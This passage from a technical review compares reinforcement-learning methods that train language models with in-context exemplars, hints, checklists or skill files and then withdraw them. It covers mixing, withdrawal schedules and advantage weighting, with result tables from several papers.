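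*Watch and Learn*, with its tasks whose rule only the exemplars revealed, includes several of these controls, although its models learned by supervised fine-tuning. These are the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B with four exemplars, or with none in the bottom row:

| Average over five tasks (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct exemplars | 66.6 | 88.6 |
| Exemplars with shuffled answers | 35.7 | 36.3 |
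| Exemplars of a different rule | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| No exemplars | 32.4 | 25.7 |

If the model had needed only the exemplars' format, length or layout, exemplars of a different rule should have worked nearly as well as correct ones. They were worse than no exemplars, because the model followed the rule they showed. This also shows a weakness in using wrong solutions as a control, since a low score may mean either that the model lacked correct information or that it followed incorrect information. Only a comparison with the score without exemplars can distinguish the two.

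The content and format of exemplars can both contribute to their benefit. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) compared ordinary exemplars for a counting task with others of matched length. Counting exemplars from a different part of the dataset and exemplars with the question text removed both helped, but less than the ordinary ones. Counting exemplars also helped more than exemplars about identifying colours or shapes.

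Lyu and colleagues showed that a model can come to depend on an example with no information relevant to the task. One of their templates put a harmful request and a refusal before every question, as an in-context example of safe behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K with and without it.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tested with refusal exemplar | Tested with plain chat template |
|---|---|---|
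| Fine-tuned with refusal exemplar | 30.2 | 27.6 |
| Fine-tuned with plain chat template | 28.9 | 33.4 |

Leaving the exemplar out of the test prompt raised the score of the model trained without it by 4.5 points. It lowered the score of the model trained with it by 2.6 points, even though the exemplar is a refusal and contains no information about mathematics. The second model still had the skill, since it scored 33.4% with the chat version of the Alpaca template, which also has no exemplar. Its lower score with the plain template was therefore a problem of format or familiarity.

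Existing tests on models trained by reinforcement learning cover parts of this design. Aissi and colleagues found large losses when they changed the prompt's layout but kept its information. In the least-privilege test, removing only the reminders caused almost no loss. Neither test involved solved examples. The missing controls would take little compute on a model such as Sharma's, since they only require running more test prompts on an existing checkpoint, without further training.

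## Does mixing prompts with and without examples prevent the failure?

One possible remedy is to leave the exemplars out of some training prompts, so that the model also earns reward for answering the bare question. If an exemplar appears with probability pᵢ at training step i, the objective becomes

Jᵢ = pᵢ · J_few + (1 − pᵢ) · J_zero.

When half the prompts include an example (pᵢ = 0.5), a model that always succeeds with an example and never without one gets an average reward of 0.5, which it can raise only by getting better at prompts without examples.

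A removal gap doesn't in itself lower a model's average reward under this objective. With pᵢ = 0.5, a model that succeeds 90% of the time with an exemplar and 50% without one averages 0.70, the same as a model that succeeds 70% of the time on both kinds of prompt.

Mixing the two kinds of prompt equally also doesn't make them contribute equally to learning. At the start of the toy model of partial carry-over, 92% of groups with an exemplar contain both successes and failures, compared with 32% of groups without one, so prompts with exemplars supply about three-quarters of the groups that are useful for learning. In the harder version, where the model solves 0.25% of bare questions, they supply about 98%, and bare prompts contribute little until training with exemplars has raised the model's success without them.

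Whether mixing is faster than zero-shot training in the toy model depends on how hard the questions are without examples. If the success rate without examples starts at 5%, a constant half-and-half mixture takes about 13% longer than zero-shot training to raise it to 50%. Training with an example in every prompt takes about 19 times as long as the mixture. If the success rate starts at 0.25%, the mixture takes less than half as long as zero-shot training.

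### An earlier result from supervised fine-tuning

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tested mixed prompts in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an early Google language model, on more than 1,800 language tasks, using both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Mixing improved performance on both kinds of prompt, although they had expected a trade-off. Zero-shot performance improved when as little as 5% of the training data was few-shot, and few-shot performance improved when at least 10% was zero-shot. The best share of few-shot prompts was anywhere from 10% to 90%, and scores in this range were higher than with either kind of prompt alone.

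Including few-shot prompts in training helped few-shot scores more consistently than zero-shot scores. When Longpre and colleagues removed these prompts from their final mixture, few-shot scores fell on all five groups of tests, by 5.5 to 13.7 points. Zero-shot scores fell on three groups and rose on the other two, by 1.4 and 3.1 points.

These results don't settle what happens in reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, every question without exemplars comes with a correct answer the model can learn from, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find a correct answer first. Exemplars also change which responses the model writes during reinforcement learning, and therefore what it can learn from, whereas the target answer in supervised fine-tuning is the same with or without them.

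### Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning

Agashe and colleagues ran the main test of mixing with actual exemplars. Their method, Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning, also withdraws the exemplars, because pᵢ falls in a straight line from 0.5 to 0. Over 500 steps,

pᵢ = 0.5 × (1 − (i − 1)/499).

Each step uses 32 questions. For each question, the algorithm adds two exemplars from the bank of 20 with probability pᵢ. It does this before sampling any rollouts, so all rollouts in a group share the same prompt. About 4,000 of the 16,000 questions in a run have exemplars.

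Two 3-billion-parameter models were trained on five tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The tasks were word sorting, ARC-1D, applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, spelling a word backwards, and combining four numbers to make 24. The table gives zero-shot success after training.

| Zero-shot success (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, plain GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B, with exemplars | Llama-3.2-3B, plain GRPO | Llama-3.2-3B, with exemplars |
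|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | 26.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Grid operations | 6.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Spelling backwards | 51.0 | 52.7 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Word sorting | 53.3 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Making 24 | 48.0 | 60.7 | 20.7 | 22.0 |

Training with exemplars helped in all ten cases, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. Half of the gains were below 4.5 points, and the smallest gains equal one or two problems on a 100-problem test. However, if the exemplars had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of ten gains would be only about 0.1%.

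The effect of exemplars before training did not reliably predict the gain after training. Exemplars raised untrained Llama's score by 4.7 points on word sorting and 1.3 points on ARC-1D, but the gains after training were 4.3 and 8.0 points, respectively. On ARC-1D, exemplars lowered untrained Qwen's score, yet Qwen did better when trained with them than without them.

In one published response, the Qwen model trained with exemplars sorts words by writing out the numerical codes of their first letters, much as the exemplars do. Its prompt contained no exemplar, so in this case at least it seems to have internalized the method. The model trained without exemplars mentions the right ordering rule but doesn't apply it.

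Agashe and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Q, a terse programming language for financial databases. The exemplars were working programs on the same topic as the new problem, without explanations. Training with these exemplars raised the share of test problems solved from 5.0% with plain GRPO to 26.3% (from about 7 to about 36 of 136). The share of valid programs fell from 89.1% to 80.9%, so the gain didn't come from better syntax. Before training, the model solved 0.4% of problems even with exemplars, but the reward gave partial credit for each unit test passed, so the model could learn from programs that didn't fully work.

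The results were less consistent with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Qwen2.5-3B, zero-shot success (%) | Plain RLOO | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Grid operations | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Spelling backwards | 63.7 | 89.7 |
| Word sorting | 20.3 | 67.3 |
| Making 24 | 23.0 | 66.0 |

The average score over the five tasks rose from 25% to 47%, but scores on two of the tasks fell. On grid operations, the model trained with exemplars scored 1.7%, hardly above the untrained model's 1.3%. Agashe and colleagues suggest that the exemplars suited these two tasks poorly. This can't be the full explanation, because when they trained the same model with GRPO, exemplars improved its results on both tasks.

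### What the ARC-1D ablation can show

Agashe and colleagues varied the share of exemplars in one experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on ARC-1D. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that the probability fell to zero in each run.

| Initial probability of exemplars | Zero-shot success (%) | Questions with exemplars, of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 4,000 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 8,000 |

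They conclude that adding exemplars too often prevents the model from learning to reason independently. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. They describe the experiment as varying the initial probability of adding exemplars, so the run that started at 1.0 presumably also ended at 0. If so, half of its questions had no exemplars, and halfway through, its probability had fallen to 0.5, where the middle run began. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when every prompt has exemplars throughout training.

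A slow start could also explain the low score, because exemplars made the untrained model worse at ARC-1D. If all problems are equally hard, exemplars cut the share of the experiment's four-rollout groups with both right and wrong answers from about 17% to 8%. The run that started at 1.0 would therefore have spent most of its early steps on prompts that gave less signal. Testing its final model with exemplars would help separate the two explanations. A much higher score would suggest that the model depended on them, and a similarly low score that it had learned less.

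The differences are also small for a test of 100 problems. The first and last runs differ by three problems, and the best and worst by eight. The standard error of the difference would be about six points if each run were tested on different problems, and probably smaller if all three were tested on the same ones. Agashe and colleagues averaged three tests, which reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not from the choice of problems. Their appendix describes these tests as repeats of the evaluation, so the results may also depend on a single training run per setting.

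Mixing and withdrawal also changed together in every run with exemplars. Two more runs, each with 4,000 exemplar prompts, could separate them. One would test mixing alone by keeping exemplars on a quarter of the questions throughout. The other would test withdrawal alone by putting exemplars on every question for the first 125 steps and on none after that. If the run with constant mixing matched the original schedule, withdrawal would be unnecessary, at least for this task.

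### Adding hints only after failure

Liao and colleagues use the model's results to decide which prompts get hints. Their method, SAGE, samples a group of rollouts on the question alone and trains on that group if at least one is correct. If all of them fail, the model reads the reference solution and writes a hint, and the algorithm samples a new group with the hint in the prompt. If that group fails too, the model writes a more detailed hint, up to a third level.

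One example problem asks for every number base b in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The mildest hint is to rewrite both numerals in terms of b. The most detailed hint gives the results, b + 7 and 9b + 7, and suggests subtracting a multiple of the first from the second to eliminate b.

The algorithm stops at the mildest hint that works because a hint that makes success nearly certain would also produce groups with no training signal. The chance of a useful group is highest when the model succeeds half the time.

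These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, all without hints:

| Average accuracy (%) | Before training | GRPO | SAGE-Light | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 70.0 |

Each method in the comparison trained for the same number of steps, but not with the same compute. SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because of its repeated sampling. SAGE-Light, which sets the hint level from the model's success rate in the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long. GRPO might have narrowed the gap with extra time for more steps or rollouts.

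Liao and colleagues also tested adding hints to every prompt, the kind of comparison missing from the ARC-1D experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 4,500 questions that went unsolved throughout an earlier training run.

| Hints in training | Average accuracy without hints (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 |
| None, 200 steps | 54.1 |
| Every prompt, 200 steps | 56.4 |
| Every prompt, 400 steps | 58.3 |
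| Only after failure (SAGE) | 59.2 |

Hints on every prompt did no visible harm. Liao and colleagues tried nine versions, combining three levels of detail with three ways of writing the hints, and at 200 steps all nine beat training without hints. Adding hints only after the model failed a prompt scored 0.9 points higher than hints on every prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. So mixing was not necessary to avoid the failure in this case, though it may have helped a little.

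Variety in the hints seems to have mattered about as much. The model scored 55.4% when each question kept the same hint for 400 steps, about 56.3% when each question rotated through ten hints, and 58.3% when a new hint was written at each step. New hints also reflect what the model can currently do, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Adding exemplars only after failure

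In *XRPO*, Bamba, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to solved exemplars. Each question first gets four rollouts without exemplars. If all four fail, the next rollouts for that question have up to two exemplars in the prompt. The algorithm looks for these among correct solutions the model wrote to similar questions earlier in training, so it needs no outside solutions.

Examples help more when they are similar to the question. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 18.6% of the training questions correctly without examples, 20.3% with random examples and 24.5% with the most similar ones.

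Unlike plain GRPO, XRPO also gives more rollouts to questions with uncertain results and a bonus to correct answers that are unusual for the model. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the exemplars, but Bamba and colleagues also ran versions without them. The table gives averages for Qwen3-1.7B on four mathematics competitions, tested zero-shot.

| Accuracy (%) | Trained with exemplars after failure | Trained without exemplars |
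|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| Single answers, no bonus in training | 34.4 | 34.3 |
| Majority of 32 answers | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| Majority of 32 answers, no bonus in training | 45.0 | 41.7 |

The exemplars added at most one point to the accuracy of single answers, and almost nothing when there was no bonus for unusual answers. The apparently larger gains in majority voting amount to five and four problems out of 120. The effect may be small because, during this model's training, the exemplars led to a correct answer on only about 4% of the hard questions.

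Bamba and colleagues also tested a plain GRPO model and an XRPO model both with and without exemplars, which gives a full two-by-two table for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Average over three competitions (%) | Tested with exemplars | Tested without exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| XRPO | 11.8 | 12.1 |

The XRPO model had no removal gap, and it outperformed the plain GRPO model without exemplars. Bamba and colleagues conclude that it internalized the reasoning strategies, making exemplars redundant at test time. But exemplars hardly helped the plain GRPO model either, so they may have been of little use on these problems. Bamba and colleagues note that the exemplars came from easier problems than the competition ones. A test for reliance would be more convincing on a task where exemplars still help a model trained without them.

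Unlike SAGE, XRPO puts rollouts with and without help into the same group. It adds exemplars only after the first four rollouts have failed, so the update may then reinforce only responses written with exemplars. Liao and colleagues object to mixed groups because the average reward combines results from different kinds of prompt. Zhang and colleagues also used mixed groups when they observed the collapse in reward without hints, but their method added hints to half of the rollouts for every question, not only after failure.

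### Guided and unguided versions of each problem

In POPE, Qu and colleagues used a fixed mixture in which each hard problem appeared once as a bare question and once with the opening of a human-written solution. They selected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each one, they looked for the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

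They compared training on this mixture with training on the bare problems alone, and repeated the comparison with 1,000 easier problems added. The scores are for single answers without guidance.

| Accuracy without guidance (%) | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems, bare only | 13.6 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, bare and guided | 15.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
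| Hard and easy problems, bare only | 2.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and easy problems, with guided versions of the hard ones | 14.0 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The guided versions helped most on the hard problems when easy problems were also present. Without guidance, the easy problems interfered with learning the hard ones, an effect Qu and colleagues demonstrated with pairs of problems. But the model had trained on these hard problems, so the left-hand column doesn't measure performance on new questions. The other two columns show results on competitions that weren't in the training set, where the guided versions added 0.1 to 6.8 points. The gains were larger on HMMT, the harder competition.

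Qu and colleagues trained on a mixture of guided and unguided problems but never on guided problems alone, so their results don't show whether the unguided ones were necessary. Setlur and colleagues' models improved on unguided problems after training only on guided ones, but neither paper directly compares the two approaches.

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) compares mixed and unmixed training for robots, but with different wordings of an instruction in place of examples. The method looks for wordings that lead the robot to succeed. Updating the model under both the standard wording and the alternative one led to higher success in training than updating under either alone. This supports mixing, but success during training may include attempts with the alternative wording, so it may not reflect only performance with the standard one.

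Mixing doesn't guarantee good transfer, however. Qu and colleagues trained two models with different instructions, and half of the prompts in each run came without guidance. The model told not to restate the opening of the solution still solved fewer problems without guidance than the other model did.

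## How should examples be withdrawn during training?

If a developer withdraws exemplars too early, the model still fails almost every question without them, and most groups become zero-signal groups again. Withdrawing them late leaves few training steps on the zero-shot prompts that people will use. By then, the model may also succeed so often with exemplars that few-shot prompts provide little signal either.

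In the toy model of partial carry-over, the best time to withdraw exemplars depends on how hard the questions are. The table shows how long the model takes to reach 50% zero-shot success when every prompt includes an exemplar until a chosen point and none does afterwards. Times are multiples of the time that zero-shot training takes.

| Few-shot success at withdrawal | Zero-shot success starts at 5% | Zero-shot success starts at 0.25% |
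|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 91% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 98% | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 1.39 |

The fastest schedule withdraws the exemplar when prompts with and without it give equally strong gradients. Gradient strength depends on p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This has the same value at 9% and 91%, so the gradients match when the few-shot failure rate equals the zero-shot success rate. The easier version reaches that point at 91% few-shot success and the harder one at about 98.7%. Withdrawing exemplars at 91% in both cases would make training on the harder version take almost 80% longer than necessary.

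### From three exemplars to none

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine, first with three exemplars in every prompt, then with two, then with none. GPT-5.2 wrote the exemplars, which show a model reasoning, searching, reading the results and answering, with each part inside its own tags. Four-fifths of the reward depended on an exact match with the reference answer. The rest depended on format, with a small penalty for never searching.

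With Ye and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 49.12% exact match on five question sets, compared with 41.78% for the best baseline, another reinforcement learning method with search. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.16%, about 9 points above its best baseline. The baselines differ from the method in more than their use of exemplars, so these results don't show how much the exemplars or their withdrawal contributed.

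With the 7-billion-parameter model, response length was fairly stable while the prompts had exemplars. It dropped when the exemplars were removed, then gradually recovered, and the number of valid searches rose during the final stage. Reward stayed fairly steady throughout, which suggests that the model could already do most of what the reward required by the time the last two exemplars were removed.

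Ye and colleagues also tried a more gradual schedule, with a one-exemplar stage before the final stage. It did much worse on all five question sets. The table shows results for two of them, along with the same model's scores before this training.

| Exact match (%) | TriviaQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 40.8 | 25.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved documents | 58.5 | 23.5 |
| Three exemplars, two, none | 75.4 | 53.6 |
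| Three exemplars, two, one, none | 20.8 | 26.8 |

They blame premature stopping. The model from the four-stage run finished over 80% of questions within two searches, and they argue that the extra stage weakened its ability to reason over several turns. But stopping early can't easily explain the TriviaQA score, which is about half of what the untrained model gets without searching. Something else probably went wrong in that run. The model may have worded correct answers differently from the reference answers, which an exact-match test would mark wrong. When the untrained model reasoned step by step, it scored only 18.5% on TriviaQA, so its score was already very sensitive to how it answered.

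The two runs may not have had equal training either. The published algorithm gives each stage its own subset of questions and the same number of steps, but Ye and colleagues don't report the subset size or the step count for the ablation. If each stage stayed the same length, the four-stage run trained for a third longer. If the total stayed the same, the share of training without exemplars fell from a third to a quarter. Neither difference seems large enough to cause such a loss, but without the figures, readers can't separate the effect of the extra stage from that of the amount of training.

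A more gradual schedule was therefore not safer here. Lu and colleagues found a similar result with skill files, where five stages did worse than three, but neither experiment isolates the cause. Ye and colleagues also didn't train a model with three exemplars throughout and then test it without them, so their results can't show whether the exemplars needed to be withdrawn during training at all.

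### Reducing the weight of hinted rollouts

A developer can also keep the help but give the assisted rollouts less weight. *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with hints. The model first attempts each question eight times without help. If all eight attempts fail, it reads the reference solution, writes four hints, and makes eight new attempts with each hint. One failed question can therefore add 32 hinted rollouts to the update, while its eight unaided rollouts contribute nothing.

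They call the resulting problem *hinted reward shift*. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, the advantages of hinted rollouts stayed about as large as those of unaided rollouts, or larger, but the gradients from the two were often nearly perpendicular. A small update perpendicular to the gradient for unaided solving has almost no effect on unaided success, which means much of the practice with hints wasn't improving what the model could do alone. With more hints per failed question, unaided accuracy rose faster at first but later fell.

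Their remedy multiplies the advantage of every hinted rollout by a weight β, which depends on the unaided attempts:

u = (share of questions with no correct attempt) / (share with no correct attempt + share with some correct and some wrong)

β = κ · u^γ, with a maximum of 1.

Both shares are moving averages over recent steps. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and γ controls how sharply the weight falls. With κ at 1 and γ at 5, if the model fails every attempt on 60% of questions and gets mixed results on 20%, u is 0.75 and β is about 0.24. Once both shares are 30%, u is 0.5 and β is about 0.03. The hinted rollouts lose influence as unaided attempts begin to provide a learning signal. The rule needs no extra sampling, because training already includes the unaided attempts.

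Wang, Li and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed weight and two preset schedules on Qwen3-8B. All tests were without hints.

| Weight on hinted rollouts | Average over nine mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.02 |
| No hinted rollouts (plain GRPO) | 47.58 |
| Fixed | 44.96 |
| Linear decay | 48.25 |
| Exponential decay in stages | 51.25 |
| Set from unaided attempts | 53.76 |

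With a fixed weight, the model scored 2.6 points lower than with plain GRPO, but still above its starting score. Liao and colleagues saw no harm when they put hints in every prompt. Here, each failed question had four groups of hinted rollouts, which may have made the imbalance worse. The model was also learning to write hints, which plain GRPO doesn't involve, so the fixed weight may not explain the whole difference.

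The speed of the decline also mattered, and γ = 5 gave the best results of the three values tried. When the weight fell too quickly, the model lost useful feedback early in training, and when it fell too slowly, hinted rollouts kept dominating the updates. The comparison of γ values used the same nine benchmarks as the table, whereas each preset schedule appears in only one version. Some of the 2.5-point lead over exponential decay could therefore come from better tuning.

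### Schedules based on the number of steps

The simplest schedules follow the number of training steps. Agashe and colleagues, for example, reduce the probability of including exemplars linearly. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) applies the same idea to the reward, giving correct rollouts that follow expert examples a bonus that falls linearly to zero.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several step-based schedules for withdrawing parts of a grading checklist, rather than examples, from the prompt. The tasks were open-ended, such as answering medical questions, and a second model graded each response against the full checklist. The share included in the prompt varied within each group of rollouts, from the largest for one rollout to nothing for another, and declined during training.

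Reducing help along an S-shaped curve worked better than reducing it along a straight line or a power curve, and much better than keeping it constant. With the chosen settings, the drop is almost sudden. Help falls from 90% to 10% of its full level within about 3.5% of the training run, centred one-fifth of the way through, which leaves the model with almost no help for the remaining four-fifths. Even steeper curves reportedly made training unstable, while gentler or later ones led to overfitting to the checklist. The midpoint ranged from 10% to 30% of the run depending on the model, which suggests that a step count chosen for one model may not suit another.

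In their tests, keeping the whole checklist in every prompt worked worse than training without checklists. On HealthBench-500, a set of medical conversations, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.8% with a method that always kept the checklist, 52.0% after training without checklists in the prompt, and 56.4% after training with the S-curve.

However, another team did not reproduce the S-curve's advantage. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Zhou and colleagues' method to Qwen3-14B and got an average of 58.9 over eight benchmarks, compared with 67.2 for training without checklists in the prompt. In two runs they examined closely, reward fell abruptly when most of the help was removed, around step 100 of 500, and never returned to its earlier level. Part of that fall is the removal gap, since the earlier reward came from prompts with help. The low final scores are better evidence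 that the training itself went badly. The two teams used different models and training data, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

Hou and colleagues' own method changes how the model learns from help. It continues ordinary GRPO on prompts without checklists throughout. Alongside this, it samples responses with a few criteria that the model often misses, keeps the ones that score above the unaided average, and trains the model to produce them from the original prompt. They varied when this extra training stopped:

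| Step at which guidance ended | Average over three health benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Never used | 70.85 |
| 20 | 72.00 |
| 40 | 72.39 |
| 60 | 73.11 |
| 100 | 71.99 |
| Never ended | 71.06 |

Stopping in the middle of the range gave the best result, as expected from the trade-off between early and late withdrawal. But all four stopping points were within about a point of one another, and permanent guidance did no worse on average than none. The model was trained on ordinary prompts throughout, which may be why the timing mattered so little.

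### Schedules that respond to the model

Rules based on success can adjust to the model without a preset number of steps. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) add hints only when every attempt at a question fails, as Liao and colleagues do. The hints therefore become rarer as the model improves.

Hou and colleagues compared stopping guidance at a preset step with stopping it by a success-based rule. They chose the step from a pilot run, near the point where the extra reward from guidance levelled off. The success-based rule stopped guidance once the training reward had risen by 0.1 from its starting value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B scored almost the same in writing under both, with 59.4 for the preset step and 59.5 for the success-based rule. In science, the success-based rule led by 64.5 to 63.1, but the whole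 gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a small set of difficult questions on which repeated tests of the same model varied by one to three points. The success-based rule therefore seems about as good and doesn't need a pilot run, though someone still has to choose its threshold.

Success rates can also determine what the help contains. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with skill text that another model wrote from the agents' successes and failures. The method adds text for a type of task when success is low, revises it at intermediate success rates and shortens it when success is high. After training, the agents run without any remaining text. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in ALFWorld, the household game. Every run started from the same supervised warm-up, which taught the model to use skill text.

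| Skill text during training | Success without skill text (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6 ± 0.9 |
| Additions only | 72.9 ± 8.8 |
| Frozen after step 50 | 77.1 ± 4.8 |
| Adjusted to the success rate | 80.7 ± 1.5 |

Adjusting the text gave the highest and one of the steadiest results. Putting the final text back into the prompt lowered success by 1.7 points, so the agent did no worse without it. *AutoScaffold* (2026) also found that adapting the help mattered for a model of this size in ALFWorld. The agent did worse than its reinforcement learning baseline when the help was always present or never changed.

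Shi and colleagues report a score of only 57.6% for Lu and colleagues' method, which lowers the limit on skill files over training and tests whether the files are useful. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because Lu and colleagues' method has no supervised warm-up, and removing the warm-up from Shi and colleagues' own method lowered its score by 33 points.

Lin and colleagues rely more on measured usefulness. For each type of task, they smooth the difference between success rates with and without skill files. They use this difference to set how many of the eight rollouts for a task have a file in the prompt. Their formula gives about six rollouts with a file when the difference is 20 points, and one when there is no difference. The difference also determines which files to drop, though within Lu and colleagues' preset limits.

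Their agent reached 90.6% in ALFWorld without files, compared with 85.9% for Lu and colleagues' method. Most of this lead probably didn't come from the schedule. Always giving half of the rollouts a file, regardless of the measured difference, lowered the score by only 0.8 points, and keeping files that no longer helped lowered it by 1.1. The largest drop in these tests, 3.3 points, came when all rollouts for a task in the same update had the same kind of prompt. Comparing aided and unaided attempts directly therefore seems to have mattered more than the exact rate of withdrawal.

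These comparisons mostly concern hints, checklists and skill files. For solved exemplars, Ye and colleagues compared two step-based schedules, and Bamba and colleagues added exemplars only after the model failed. No published experiment compares a step-based rule with one based on success or usefulness while keeping the exemplars, model and training budget the same.

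## Can training target performance without examples directly?

A withdrawal schedule controls how much help, such as in-context examples, the model gets, but while the help lasts, training rewards any response that succeeds with it. Some methods target performance without help more directly. They still use help to produce good responses, but they choose, credit or copy those responses according to their value when the model sees only the question.

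### Rewarding hints that transfer

Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints. When all eight of the main model's rollouts on a question fail, the hint writer receives the question, one failed rollout and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The main model then produces eight new rollouts with each hint. The rollouts from the best hint replace the failed group, and the hint writer learns from the rewards of all four hints.

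The reward for a hint is

R = [1 − p_h⁸ − (1 − p_h)⁸] × exp(−max(ρ, 0) / 0.3),

where p_h is the share of the eight attempts that succeed and ρ is the reliance of the correct responses, averaged per token. The bracket is the chance of a group with both successes and failures. The exponential is 1 if the correct responses are just as probable without the hint, and it shrinks as they become more dependent on it. A hint that gives away the answer or a key calculation is supposed to get a fixed penalty of −0.2.

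With these invented numbers, the hint that produces fewer successes earns the higher reward:

| Hint | Successes | Reliance per token | Chance of a mixed group | Transfer weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a strategy | 1 of 8 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Works out a key step | 4 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Xia and colleagues' examples look similar. For a geometry problem about two moving lines, the hint writer trained with the full reward wrote an 18-word hint suggesting that the model introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and 13% of attempts succeeded. A hint writer trained without the transfer weight used 108 words to set up the coordinates and equations, and 38% of attempts succeeded.

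The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints.

| Average accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| Full HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Reliance climbed steadily during training without the transfer weight but stayed low with it. Accuracy was also 0.9 and 1.5 points higher with the weight. These differences are small, but they are useful evidence that low reliance leads to better learning, which the transfer bound couldn't show. Without the weight, HiLL did no better on Llama than Liao and colleagues' SAGE, which scored 23.9%.

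Dividing reliance by response length also lets a hint leak the answer with little effect on the reward. One published hint from full HiLL nearly gives away the length of a trapezoid's shorter diagonal. The length is exactly 25, and the hint describes it as "a result just above 25". If such a leak makes one token in a 1,000-token response 100 times as probable, it adds less than 0.005 to the average reliance per token and lowers the reward by about 1.5%.

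A HiLL training step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on Llama, which often failed every attempt in a group, and 2.6 times as long on Qwen. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, so plain GRPO might have closed some of the gap given the same training time.

### Giving more credit to unaided success

Lin and colleagues change the advantages rather than the help the model receives. In their method, SKILLC, the model attempts each task both with and without a skill file in the same update. Ordinary GRPO would favour the aided attempts in such a mixture, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' mixed groups.

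SKILLC calculates each rollout's advantage in four steps:

1. It compares the rollout's reward with the average over the whole batch, and divides by the standard deviation.
2. It makes the same comparison using only the rollouts for that task with the same kind of prompt.
3. It subtracts a correction C from the second result if the rollout had the file, and adds C if it didn't. C is roughly the difference between the two success rates, smoothed over time, and it is zero if the file doesn't help.
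4. It adds 0.4 times the corrected result to the first.

Suppose three of four attempts succeed with the file and one of four without it, so C is about 0.5. If half of all rollouts in the batch succeed, the advantages are:

| Rollout | Step 1 alone | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the file (three) | +1 | +1.03 |
| Failure with the file (one) | −1 | −1.89 |
| Success without the file (one) | +1 | +1.89 |
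| Failure without the file (three) | −1 | −1.03 |

The unaided success now counts for almost twice as much as an aided one. The advantages of the four aided rollouts add up to +1.2 instead of +2, so the calculation weakens the bias towards aided behaviour but doesn't remove it. As the gap between the two success rates closes, C shrinks to zero.

In ALFWorld, SKILLC's agent beat the agent trained with Lu and colleagues' withdrawal schedule by about 5 points when neither had files. Most of the gain came from a few kinds of task. SKILLC's agent succeeded more often at placing two objects (88.9% versus 55.5%) and at heating (94.7% versus 84.2%), but less often at picking up and placing one object (88.5% versus 100%). Lin and colleagues suggest that when a task is already easy, the difference between aided and unaided success is too small to guide the method well.

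Replacing the separate comparisons in step 2 with a joint one lowered the score by 2.2 points, so the way SKILLC assigns credit seems to matter. Training steps took modestly longer than with plain GRPO, by 26% early on and 21% near the end, when the agent no longer used any files.

### Copying selected actions

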